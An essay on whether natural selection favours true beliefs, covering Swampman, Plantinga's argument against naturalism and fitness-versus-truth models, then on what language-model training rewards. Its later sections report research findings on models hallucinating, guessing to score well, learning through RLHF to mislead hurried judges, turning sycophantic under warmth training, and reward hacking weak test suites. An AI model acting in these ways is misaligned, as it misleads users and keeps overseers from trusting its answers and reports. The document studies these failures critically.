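In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends. It has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on a selected-effect account its eyes have no function, and Graham's default right does not apply to them. Yet Swampman avoids trees as well as Davidson did, and many people find it absurd to deny that it sees them.

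Some defenders accept the conclusion. They say that their theories describe what beliefs and perceptions really are, and that our everyday skill at recognising them doesn't make us experts on their nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this defence for such theories in general. People could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemistry, but they would have misidentified a liquid that only looked like it. Graham gives a milder answer in *Functions, Warrant, History* (2014). He argues that functions need a history, but that trial-and-error learning and self-repair can provide one, just as natural selection can, so Swampman might acquire functions fairly soon.

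Neither reply changes the fact that Swampman's eyes are as reliable on the first morning as Davidson's were, because reliability depends on how a thing works now and where it is used. A history of selection is evidence of reliability, so it gives us reason to expect a chimpanzee's eyes to be good before we test them. We would have no such reason for a thing that lightning had just assembled. After an afternoon of watching Swampman avoid trees, we would have his behavior as evidence, and his origins would matter much less.

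### What the selecting test must depend on

Campbell's relatives belonged to small independent churches in Appalachia, and he noticed that his scheme fitted these churches as well as it fitted science. They varied, split and multiplied, and only some lasted. A church that lasts has shown that it can keep its members, which is no evidence that its doctrines are true. Languages are an even simpler case. Portuguese and Romanian both descend from Latin through variation and selection, but Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal. Romanian would work just as well there with a few extra words for local activities such as cork harvesting.

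So in *Evolution and Cognition* he added a condition. A history of selection supports a belief to the extent that the facts about the world plausibly helped to select that belief over its rivals. Stein and Lipton (1989) quote an earlier passage in which he said the "central insight" of his approach was that the selection must involve the real world. A radar blip supports the belief that an aeroplane is in the sky because the aeroplane reflected the beam. A flock of birds might produce a similar blip, so the support is not conclusive. If the radar could have produced the blip by itself, the blip gives hardly any support.

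The world is never the only influence on which beliefs are selected. Campbell compared knowledge to a mosaic of a street scene, whose appearance depends on the size and colour of the stones as well as on the street. A scientific community also has to recruit members, find them jobs and keep them loyal, and a belief can be selected because it serves these needs, whether or not it is true. Campbell observed that people say natural selection would not have given us untrustworthy eyes, but never make the same argument about untrustworthy colleagues. He thought that where scientists can trust one another, it is because of fragile social arrangements.

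The other accounts also require true beliefs to pass the test more often than false ones, as a deliberate check does. Otherwise, surviving the test is no evidence of truth. Quine's remark explains good inductions only if bad ones tend to kill the animals that make them. Dretske's indicators must have been kept because they indicated something, and Graham's faculties because they produced true beliefs. The condition is easy to accept for beliefs about walls and branches, where a mistake hurts, but much less clear for beliefs that can help an animal survive whether or not they are true.

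## Does natural selection favour true beliefs or only useful ones?

Natural selection acts on an animal's beliefs only through the behaviour they cause, and a false belief can sometimes cause useful behaviour. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga concludes from this that people who think unguided evolution produced their minds have no good reason to trust them. He first published the argument in 1991, and philosophers still disagree about whether it fails and, if so, where.

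### Plantinga's argument

Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, directs his argument at people who accept two claims together. Naturalism (N) is the view that there is no God or anything like God. The other claim (E) is that human minds evolved in the way current biology describes. He has no quarrel with evolution itself, since he thinks God could have guided it. He calls our faculties, such as memory, perception and reasoning, reliable (R) if the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. The argument has four steps:

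1. Given N and E, the probability of R is low, or nobody can say what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a reason to stop believing R.
3. Anyone who has a reason to stop believing R has a reason to doubt every belief that their faculties produce.
4. The combination of N and E is one of those beliefs, so nobody who follows the argument can rationally accept it.

To support the first step, Plantinga imagines creatures much like us and lists four ways in which their beliefs might relate to their behaviour:

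- Beliefs do not cause behaviour at all.
- Beliefs cause behaviour through their physical properties but not through their content, much as a shout might start an avalanche whatever the words mean.
- The content of beliefs causes behaviour, but the behaviour is harmful.
- The content of beliefs causes behaviour, and the behaviour is helpful.

If the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour, selection cannot weed out false ones. Plantinga sets aside the case where content guides behaviour harmfully, which he thinks is very unlikely. Even where content guides helpful behaviour, he argues, the beliefs need not be true. In his example, a prehistoric man named Paul runs away from a tiger. Paul might want to be eaten but doubt that this tiger will eat him, so he runs off to find a better one. Actions depend on beliefs and desires together, so a strange desire can make up for a false belief.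 Paul's errors could also be systematic. If he thinks every animal is a witch, his belief "that witch is dangerous" is always false but still keeps him away from tigers.

Plantinga then puts rough numbers on the possibilities. He gives a probability of 0.7 that content has no effect on behaviour, in which case the chance of reliable faculties is 0.2. If content does guide behaviour, he allows a chance of 0.9. The total is

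0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

One of Plantinga's own alternative estimates contradicts his claim that other reasonable estimates give much the same result. If content is as likely as not to affect behaviour, the probability that the creatures' faculties are reliable is 0.55, so they are probably reliable. The stories about Paul also contribute very little, because 0.56 of the 0.59 chance that the faculties are unreliable comes from the claim that content probably has no effect on what a purely physical creature does.

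A naturalist may answer that the content of a belief is a physical feature of the brain and so affects behaviour. Plantinga replies that this feature would cause the same behaviour whether the belief was true or false, so we should give each belief an even chance of being true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, each with a 0.5 probability of being true, the chance that at least three-quarters are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

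Plantinga supports the second step with analogies. In one, an astronaut finds something like a radio on a distant planet. It produces English sentences about things she knows nothing about, such as whether Caesar had eggs on toast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. At first she believes them. Then she remembers that she has no idea who made the device or what it is for, so she no longer has a reason to believe it. Plantinga adds that scientists could not restore our confidence in our own faculties by testing them, because we would need the same faculties to understand the results.

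### Are the probabilities right?

Plantinga's figure of 10⁻⁵⁸ assumes that each belief is true or false independently of the others. But beliefs that come from the same pair of eyes tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a creature's faculties are equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Each belief still has an even chance of being true, but the chance that at least three-quarters of 1,000 beliefs are true is about one half. That isn't very reassuring, but it is far higher than Plantinga's figure, and it doesn't yet account for selection.

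Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, objects to Plantinga's assumption that each belief is as likely to be true as false. He imagines a watchman who looks out for wanted criminals. The watchman is reliable if he usually raises the alarm for wanted people and rarely does so for others. If half the passers-by are wanted, and a person he raises the alarm for is still only 50% likely to be wanted, then he must be as likely to raise it for others as for wanted people. Giving every belief an even chance of being true therefore assumes that the faculty producing it doesn't respond to the world, which is close to what Plantinga set out to prove.

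Plantinga's reason for the even chance is that a belief's truth adds nothing to the usefulness of the behaviour it causes. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, explain why this is not enough. A low barometer reading is a very good sign of rain if you don't know that a storm is coming, but it adds no information about rain once you do. In the same way, the truth of an animal's beliefs may make no further difference to its survival once we fix how it behaves, and yet animals with true beliefs may behave in useful ways far more often. Blondé (2023), in *EVAAN*, reports a similar reply from the philosopher Michael Deem, that one could equally say selection favours only adaptive behaviour and not showy plumage, yet peacocks have it.

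Fitelson and Sober also object to the stories about Paul. Zebras run away from lions instead of shooting them because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because running works better. Selection can only act on variants that actually arise. Plantinga has shown only that we can imagine minds full of useful errors, and he would need to show that such minds were available to our ancestors. Marques Segundo adds that selection requires differences between individuals. If some creatures form true beliefs 90% of the time and others 50%, we can't assume that the less accurate ones did just as well.

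The largest part of Plantinga's doubt, the claim that content has no effect on behaviour, is harder to settle. *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief* (Law, 2012) argues that selection could favour true beliefs even if this claim were correct, provided that what a belief is about depends partly on the behaviour it tends to produce. Suppose a certain brain state, combined with thirst, regularly sends an animal to the river. That state is more plausibly a belief that there is water at the river than a belief that there is water up a tree. If so, selection for states that get thirsty animals to water also favours true beliefs about where water is. Both this argument and Plantinga's 0.7 rely on disputed theories of content.

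### Does a low probability undermine belief?

Even if the probability of 0.41 were correct, it would not show that naturalists should stop trusting their minds. Fitelson and Sober point out that naturalists may have other grounds for thinking their faculties reliable, or may not need any grounds. If nobody can work out the probability, that is not enough reason for distrust either. Few physicists could say how probable special relativity is given only that birds fly, but this gives them no reason to doubt the theory.

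The astronaut's radio supports Plantinga better than birds support his critics, because an instrument's origin does bear on whether it works. But she could test the radio on something she can see, such as the colour of her glove. Plantinga answers that nobody can test all of their faculties at once in this way. He is right, but Fitelson and Sober note that theists can't do so either. Someone who trusts her reasoning because she believes an honest God designed it has used that reasoning to reach the belief.

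They also think the third step goes too far. A person who gives up the claim that at least 90% of her beliefs are true may still hold that at least half of them are. In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga replied to four of their objections. He has also conceded that they found an error in a preliminary version of his argument, but he maintains that the main argument is unaffected.

The premise that selection works on belief only through behaviour still stands, as does the claim that nobody can test all of their faculties without using them. Plantinga hasn't shown that the probability of reliable faculties is low. His weaker claim, that nobody can put a figure on it, may well be right, but general doubt doesn't follow from it. His argument leaves open how often selection for useful behaviour produces accurate beliefs, and several researchers have tried to answer this for perception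 with mathematics and simulations.

### Fitness beats truth

Suppose that an animal chooses between pools that contain from 1 to 6 units of salt, and that both too little and too much are bad for it:

| Units of salt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Its senses can give it only two experiences. If it sees pools as "low" (1 to 3) or "high" (4 to 6), it gets an average of 3.33 whichever it chooses, so its eyes don't help it choose. If it sees them as "3 or 4" or "the rest", it gets 6 by choosing "3 or 4" and an average of 2 by choosing "the rest". Selection will favour the second way of seeing, although it makes the saltiest pool look the same as the freshest.

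The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks that all perception is useful rather than true. In his interface theory, what we see is like the icons on a computer screen, which help us use the machine by hiding how it works. For example, two files in the same folder on the screen may be far apart on the disk.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a 2017 draft by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, offers a theorem in support. It compares two strategies for using the same sensory signals. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out the single most probable cause of each signal, then picks the signal whose most probable cause gives it the most fitness. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy considers every possible cause of each signal, weights the fitness from each cause by its probability, and picks the signal with the highest average.

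Their numerical example has three foods and two signals, which we can think of as smells:

| Food | Share of all food | Payoff | Chance of a sweet smell | Chance of a sour smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A sweet smell most likely comes from B and a sour one from C, so the Truth animal compares B's payoff of 4 with C's payoff of 3 and chooses sweet. The Fitness-only animal compares the average payoff of each smell. A sweet smell has probabilities of 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13 of coming from A, B and C, which gives an average of 5. A sour smell has probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives an average of 6.6, so the Fitness-only animal chooses sour. It usually gets C, the poorest food, but one time in five it gets A, which has a payoff of 20.

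According to the theorem, if an animal has n different signals, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

(n − 3) / (n − 1),

taken over all possible payoffs and all possible frequencies of the states of the world. With four signals this is 1/3, and with 100 it is about 0.98. The published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), concludes that selection does not favour accurate perception.

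The theorem seems to show much less than this. The Fitness-only animal does well because it has the right probabilities for foods A, B and C. The Truth animal has the same information but discards everything except its best guess. Someone who insures her house is following the Fitness-only strategy, because she acts on the chance of a fire even though the most probable outcome is no fire. Nobody would say she is ignoring the truth about fires. The bound also counts every possible set of payoffs, including ones that real animals are unlikely to meet, in which almost identical quantities of salt have very different payoffs.

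Prakash and colleagues say that they described both strategies in terms of probabilities about the world only to compare them. In their view, an animal draws perceptual conclusions within its own set of representations, which need not resemble the world at all. The theorem does not seem to support this view, because the winning animal would lose its advantage if its probabilities about the foods were wrong.

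### One pair of eyes for many goals

The salt pools are a stronger case for Hoffman than the theorem, because there the inaccurate way of seeing carries more useful information. But the animal in that example has only one task. Suppose it also drinks from the pools, and that for drinking, pools with 1 to 3 units yield a benefit of 6 and the others yield nothing. An animal that sees "low" and "high" now gets 6 when it drinks, while one that sees "3 or 4" and "the rest" gets an average of 3 whichever it chooses. If the two tasks are equally common, the accurate animal averages 4.67 and the other 4.5.

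*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) reports a set of evolutionary simulations. Each began with 1,000 creatures that saw every quantity from 1 to 11 as either red or green, in a random pattern. In each generation, the creatures made 100 choices between quantities. They knew the payoffs for the current task and picked the colour with the higher average payoff. Those that collected more had more offspring, which inherited the parent's colour pattern with occasional mutations. After 1,500 generations, the researchers counted the most common pattern as accurate if the red quantities were all higher or all lower than the green ones. They varied the number of tasks and ran 1,000 simulations for each number.

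| Number of different tasks | Simulations in which an accurate pattern was most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Selection in the simulations could favour accuracy with only two tasks, rather than hundreds, if the tasks differed enough. Many of the randomly chosen tasks in the first set of simulations were much alike. A second set used just two tasks and varied how much their payoffs overlapped. When the payoffs were nearly identical, 90% of simulations ended with an inaccurate pattern. When they overlapped by about half, 91% ended with an accurate one, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all of them did.

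The disagreement is about whether one fixed way of seeing has to serve many different goals. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers changing payoffs, because Fitness-only does at least as well whatever the current payoffs are. This is compatible with Berke's results, because the theorem takes an animal's signals as given and compares two ways of choosing between them, while Berke's creatures all choose in the Fitness-only way, by average payoff, and evolve their signals. When the same signals have to serve many tasks, the most useful ones turn out to be accurate.

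If an animal could see the world differently each time its goal changed, useful distortions could return. Berke and colleagues argue that people can't do this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. They acknowledge that the wider claim, that our goals do not change what we see, is controversial, and they make their conclusion conditional on it. They also allow that Hoffman may be right about an animal such as a dung beetle, which may have only one use for its ball of dung. A creature that can only tell whether a quantity is above 5 counts as accurate here, so the simulations show only that selection can preserve the order of things in the world.

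### The smoke-detector principle

Even an animal with excellent senses should often act as if something false were true. Suppose that failing to flee from a predator costs 99 and that fleeing from nothing costs 1. If p is the chance that a noise comes from a predator, staying costs 99 × p on average and fleeing costs 1 × (1 − p). Fleeing is better when

99 × p > 1 − p, or p > 0.01.

So the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse called this the smoke-detector principle, because people accept false alarms from burnt toast in return for a smoke detector that never misses a fire.

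Whether most alarms are false depends on how common the weaker signs of danger are. Suppose that an animal hears 1,000 noises:

| Noise | Times heard | Chance of a predator | Predators | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint rustle | 600 | 0.5% | 3 | 597 |
| Loud rustle | 300 | 2% | 6 | 294 |
| Snapping twig | 80 | 10% | 8 | 72 |
| Growl | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |

The best policy is to ignore faint rustles and run from everything else. The animal then flees 400 times, 370 of them false alarms. Its total loss is 667, with 370 from the false alarms and 297 from the three predators it misses. An animal that ran only when a predator was more likely than not would have four false alarms but miss 17 predators, for a total loss of 1,687.

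The philosopher James Sage, whose work Blondé discusses, uses a case like this to argue that selection can favour false beliefs. An over-cautious animal survives because it repeatedly believes that a predator is nearby. But an animal could behave the same way without a false belief, by correctly registering a 2% chance of a predator and running anyway. The two animals would behave differently if the losses from fleeing changed. If fleeing means abandoning food in a famine, a loss of 33 instead of 1, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a predator is above 25%. The animal that knows the chances will stay put when it hears a twig snap, while the one that believes in a predator each time will keep running. Selection should therefore favour correct estimates where such losses vary a lot. Where they have always been much the same, a crude alarm works just as well and may need less brain.

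Selection could also favour milder distortions. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes an example of Christopher Peacocke's in which a prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and so escapes sooner. This error is useful as long as the animal misjudges only its distance from predators. If it also saw a 30-foot ravine as 20 feet wide, it might try to jump it.

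### Which beliefs does selection support?

Plantinga asked whether our faculties as a whole are reliable. Fitelson and Sober doubt that this question has a single answer, and would estimate reliability separately for each subject. They would not be surprised, given evolution, if people were very good at practical matters that affect survival and rather worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. Plantinga himself remarks that hardly anyone needs to prove Gödel's theorems to survive and reproduce. His argument starts from an 1881 letter in which Darwin wondered whether anyone could trust the convictions of a mind that had developed from those of lower animals. Plantinga acknowledges that two of his critics think Darwin probably meant religious and philosophical convictions rather than beliefs such as that the teapot is in the cupboard.

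The philosophers Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins answer evolutionary debunking arguments by assessing one kind of belief at a time. According to a debunking argument, the causes of a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, so people have no good reason to hold it unless they can find other support. Ancestors who were wrong about where a cliff ended often died, so selection would not have given us our beliefs about cliffs if they were false, and we can trust them a good deal. Selection gives us little or no reason to trust our untutored opinions about the age of the universe, because ancestors who were wrong about it were no worse off.

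The answer can differ even between outputs of the same faculty. In the table of noises, missing a predator harmed the animal far more than a false alarm did. The animal was safe 597 of the 600 times it stayed where it was, but a predator was present only 30 of the 400 times it ran. An observer who knew only the animal's evolutionary history would have good reason to trust its signs of calm far more than its signs of fear.

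A belief that selection does not support may still be true, and people may have other evidence for it. For example, we test theories about the age of the universe with instruments, which we read with eyes that selection shaped. Some inherited habits of reasoning may also work on subjects our ancestors never thought about. Fitelson and Sober suggest that the rule "if A then B; A; therefore B" may be as useful in quantum physics as in avoiding tigers. *What's wrong with the evolutionary argument against naturalism?* (2011) adds that we learn much of what we know from other people instead of inheriting it, and that science is useful partly because our unaided thinking is unreliable.

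Blondé argues that our ancestors judged possible leaders and partners by their intelligence, which they could test by seeing whether someone's checkable beliefs were true. Selection would then have favoured true beliefs on checkable subjects but not on metaphysical ones. Since naturalism is itself metaphysical, he thinks naturalists should distrust their own belief in it. His account of our ancestors is speculative, as he partly concedes. Even if it is right, it shows only that naturalists can't appeal to selection to support their view, and most would appeal to arguments instead.

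Morality is perhaps the most disputed case. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that evolution presents them with a dilemma. Selection helps to explain why nearly all parents believe they ought to look after their children, because parents who did left more descendants. If selection had no connection with independent moral truths, our moral beliefs would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists say instead that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths, they offer a worse scientific explanation than the simple one about descendants.

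Street concludes that realism is false and that moral truths depend in some way on our own attitudes. She does not conclude that all our moral beliefs are unjustified. A realist may reply that people can correct their inherited values by thinking about them, as many have done with the tendency to care less about strangers. Street answers that we can assess one value only by relying on others, which selection has also influenced.

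## What does the training of language models select for?

A language model's developers choose the formula that scores its answers in training, so we can work out whether true answers score better than false ones at each stage. For human evolution, we can only guess how often false beliefs killed our ancestors.

### Predicting what people write

In the first stage, where the model predicts text, the score is the log loss. If the model gave probability q to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is

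loss = −log q.

The loss on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the word, 0.69 if it gave the word a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave the word a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the whole text.

Suppose that 100 passages in the training text contain the words "the capital of Australia is", and that 70 continue with "Canberra" and 30, wrongly, with "Sydney". A model that can't tell the passages apart has to give Canberra the same probability q in all of them, and Sydney 1 − q. Its average loss is

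−0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q).

| Probability given to Canberra | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

Suppose 70% of writers give the true answer to a question and 30% make the same mistake. If a model gives the true answer probability q, its loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where the slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 99% has more than twice the loss of a model that repeats the mistake as often as the writers do. For any number of possible continuations, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text.

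A better model also uses the context. Suppose that 50 of the passages come from atlases, which all have Canberra, and 50 from a forum, where 20 writers put Canberra and 30 put Sydney. A model that distinguishes the sources can cut its loss to 0.34 by giving Canberra a probability of 1 in an atlas and 0.4 on the forum, where it gives the wrong answer, Sydney, a probability of 0.6. Text prediction does select for a lot of true information, because people write a lot of it down, but it rewards predicting a widespread error as much as predicting an equally widespread truth.

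### Facts that appear only once

Errors in the training text can cause a language model to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, but a good predictor would do so even if it had trained only on true statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for an idealised case. One of its examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People often post such things, so a good predictor has to assign some probability to new sentences like it, with other names and other sandwiches. Those probabilities are useful in a phone that suggests the next word, but a model that generates text from them will produce some false statements about what people ate.

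To estimate how many falsehoods a good predictor will produce, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list, she can expect about one in five of the next birds she sees to belong to a species she hasn't seen yet. Similarly, if a fifth of the statements in the training text report facts that appear nowhere else in it, then about a fifth of future statements will report facts that are new to the model. A good predictor must give such statements about a fifth of its probability. But nothing in the training text distinguishes the true new statements from the countless false ones, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods.

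The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − two small terms.

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as possible falsehoods outnumber facts. Miscalibration here is the mismatch between how likely the model is to generate statements and how often those statements occur in real text. It does not measure how well a chatbot's stated confidence matches its record. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that none of the facts is false, and that the unseen candidates are about equally likely to be true.

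The theorem does not cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or facts that appear many times in the training data. Titles of books and articles are in the second group, since they appear on authors' web pages, in catalogues and in other people's references. So statistics do not force a good predictor to invent references, although models have been notorious for it. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store all the titles. The same probably applies to the court decisions that ChatGPT made up for the two lawyers, if reports of real decisions are repeated as widely as book titles.

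### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their main idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

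Suppose we use a language model to sort statements into valid and invalid. The test set is half true statements and half random errors. We call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then

share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × share sorted wrongly − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total frequency in the text. Training on log loss drives this gap towards zero, because if the total probability were too high or too low, rescaling it to match the frequency would reduce the loss.

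A birthday example shows how the formula works. The training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, so the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and no date reaches it. The sorter therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies the true half of the test set. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 0.997, which matches the model's actual error rate when it names a date, 364/365, to three decimal places.

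For facts without a pattern, the minimum expected error rate depends on the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20% of them wrong. It should hardly ever get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times. According to the *Nature* version, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support this relationship.

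The inequality also covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning and so spells the word first, counts letters reliably. A better model can avoid errors of this sort, but it still can't work out a birthday from text that doesn't contain it.

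OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions and otherwise prints "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts text very badly, since people writing an obituary, for example, give the date. The paper's theorems apply to the base model. Later training can teach it to abstain, though this usually makes its probabilities match the text less closely.

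### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues think language models still guess when unsure, even after later training, because most tests reward guessing. Of the ten influential tests they looked at, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it lower than an answer with factual errors. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model lowers its expected score by abstaining.

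They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The last two rows of the table show two ways of scoring the same answers.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score if wrong answers cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

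o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it is wrong nearly four times as often. When told that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question. Its right answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong ones to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so it had been declining questions it was very likely to get wrong.

The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth

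p − (1 − p) × L

on average, which is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some level of confidence t, the examiner sets

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.75 it is 3 and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 as the penalty for t = 0.75.) Giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error has the same effect. Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the penalty in the question, because the right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. For example, a made-up load limit for a lift does much more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym.

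The mathematics in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is hard to fault, but the paper seems to overstate how much public tests are to blame for hallucination. A developer chooses the rewards for its own models and can penalise wrong answers even if public leaderboards don't. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it scores below o4-mini on accuracy.

### What raters approve of

Preference tuning rewards the answers that raters like better. It selects against errors that raters can recognise, and has reduced how often models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that the reward contains no incentive for truth at all. The claim is more accurate when raters can't recognise the errors.

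Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested such a case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic form of preference tuning. They gave a small language model questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The researchers tuned the model towards a reward model in two separate runs. The reward model had learned from people's general comparisons of chatbot answers in one run, and from people's verdicts on arguments of this kind in the other.

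They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after tuning. The judges could read the passage, had three minutes per question and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. They did not know which version of the model had produced each answer.

| Reward model learned from | Answers the judges approved | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
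|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot comparisons | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Verdicts on this task | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The share of right answers hardly changed in either run. With only two answers to choose from, judges who are wrong 58.5% of the time do worse than chance. In the second run, the same judges, given the same three minutes, caught 59% of the wrong answers before tuning but only 35% afterwards. They reported that the tuned models selected or invented supporting evidence and gave consistent but untrue arguments.

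Nobody had asked for misleading arguments, but the tuning procedure kept whatever changes raised the score, and an argument that persuades a hurried judge raises it whether or not the conclusion is true. The language models were small and dated from 2023, and judges with more time would have caught more misleading arguments. But people who use a chatbot to save time are often in the same position as the hurried judges in the experiment.

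### Training for warmth

Selecting for one trait can also change another that nobody scored. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had every chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They used 1,617 conversations, according to their earlier draft, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. This isolates a quality that raters may well like, though it isn't preference tuning, because no rater scored anything.

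The researchers then asked the original and the warm models factual questions from four tests, including 500 from a test of medical knowledge. The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test and the model. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points to the error rate on the medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, so the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract overstates the effect on plain questions.

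The gap between the warm and the original models also depended on what the user added to a question. It grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London".

Several controls suggest that the warm tone itself was responsible. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models' replies were shorter, but an increase of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Four of the five warm models did as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

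A plausible explanation from Ibrahim and colleagues is that a warm tone tends to go with agreement in human writing, because people who want to be kind often avoid contradicting each other. A model that learns the tone from such writing may learn to agree too. The warm models became less accurate even though the rewritten replies were meant to keep their content.

### What the checker passes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes closest to selecting for truth, since a program tests each answer. But it selects for truth only as far as the test separates right answers from wrong ones. If the program checks only the final number in a mathematics problem, a faulty derivation that reaches the right number receives the full reward. On a true-or-false question, a blind guess passes half the time.

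Suppose 40% of the programs a model writes are correct. All the correct programs pass a set of tests, and so do 30% of the incorrect ones, so a program that passes has a 69% chance of being correct. Developers then train the model to pass these tests. If 40% of its programs are still correct but 90% of the incorrect ones now pass, the pass rate rises from 58% to 94%, while the chance that a passing program is correct falls to 43%. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score improves but the result it was supposed to measure does not.

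In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each programming problem, because they had noticed that students who check programs usually write two or three simple tests. They counted a program as correct only if it passed the whole set, 34 tests on average. After training, the share of programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that was correct barely rose. The students' rate of wrong verdicts went from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some programs passed every test the students wrote and were still partly wrong, and the code had become harder to read.

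Two tests per problem is a deliberately weak checker. More tests would let fewer wrong programs pass, but they would not change the reward for guessing. If a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both receive no reward, training favours the guess here too. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model trained in the usual way that writes "I'll guess 1" after running out of approaches to a geometry problem.

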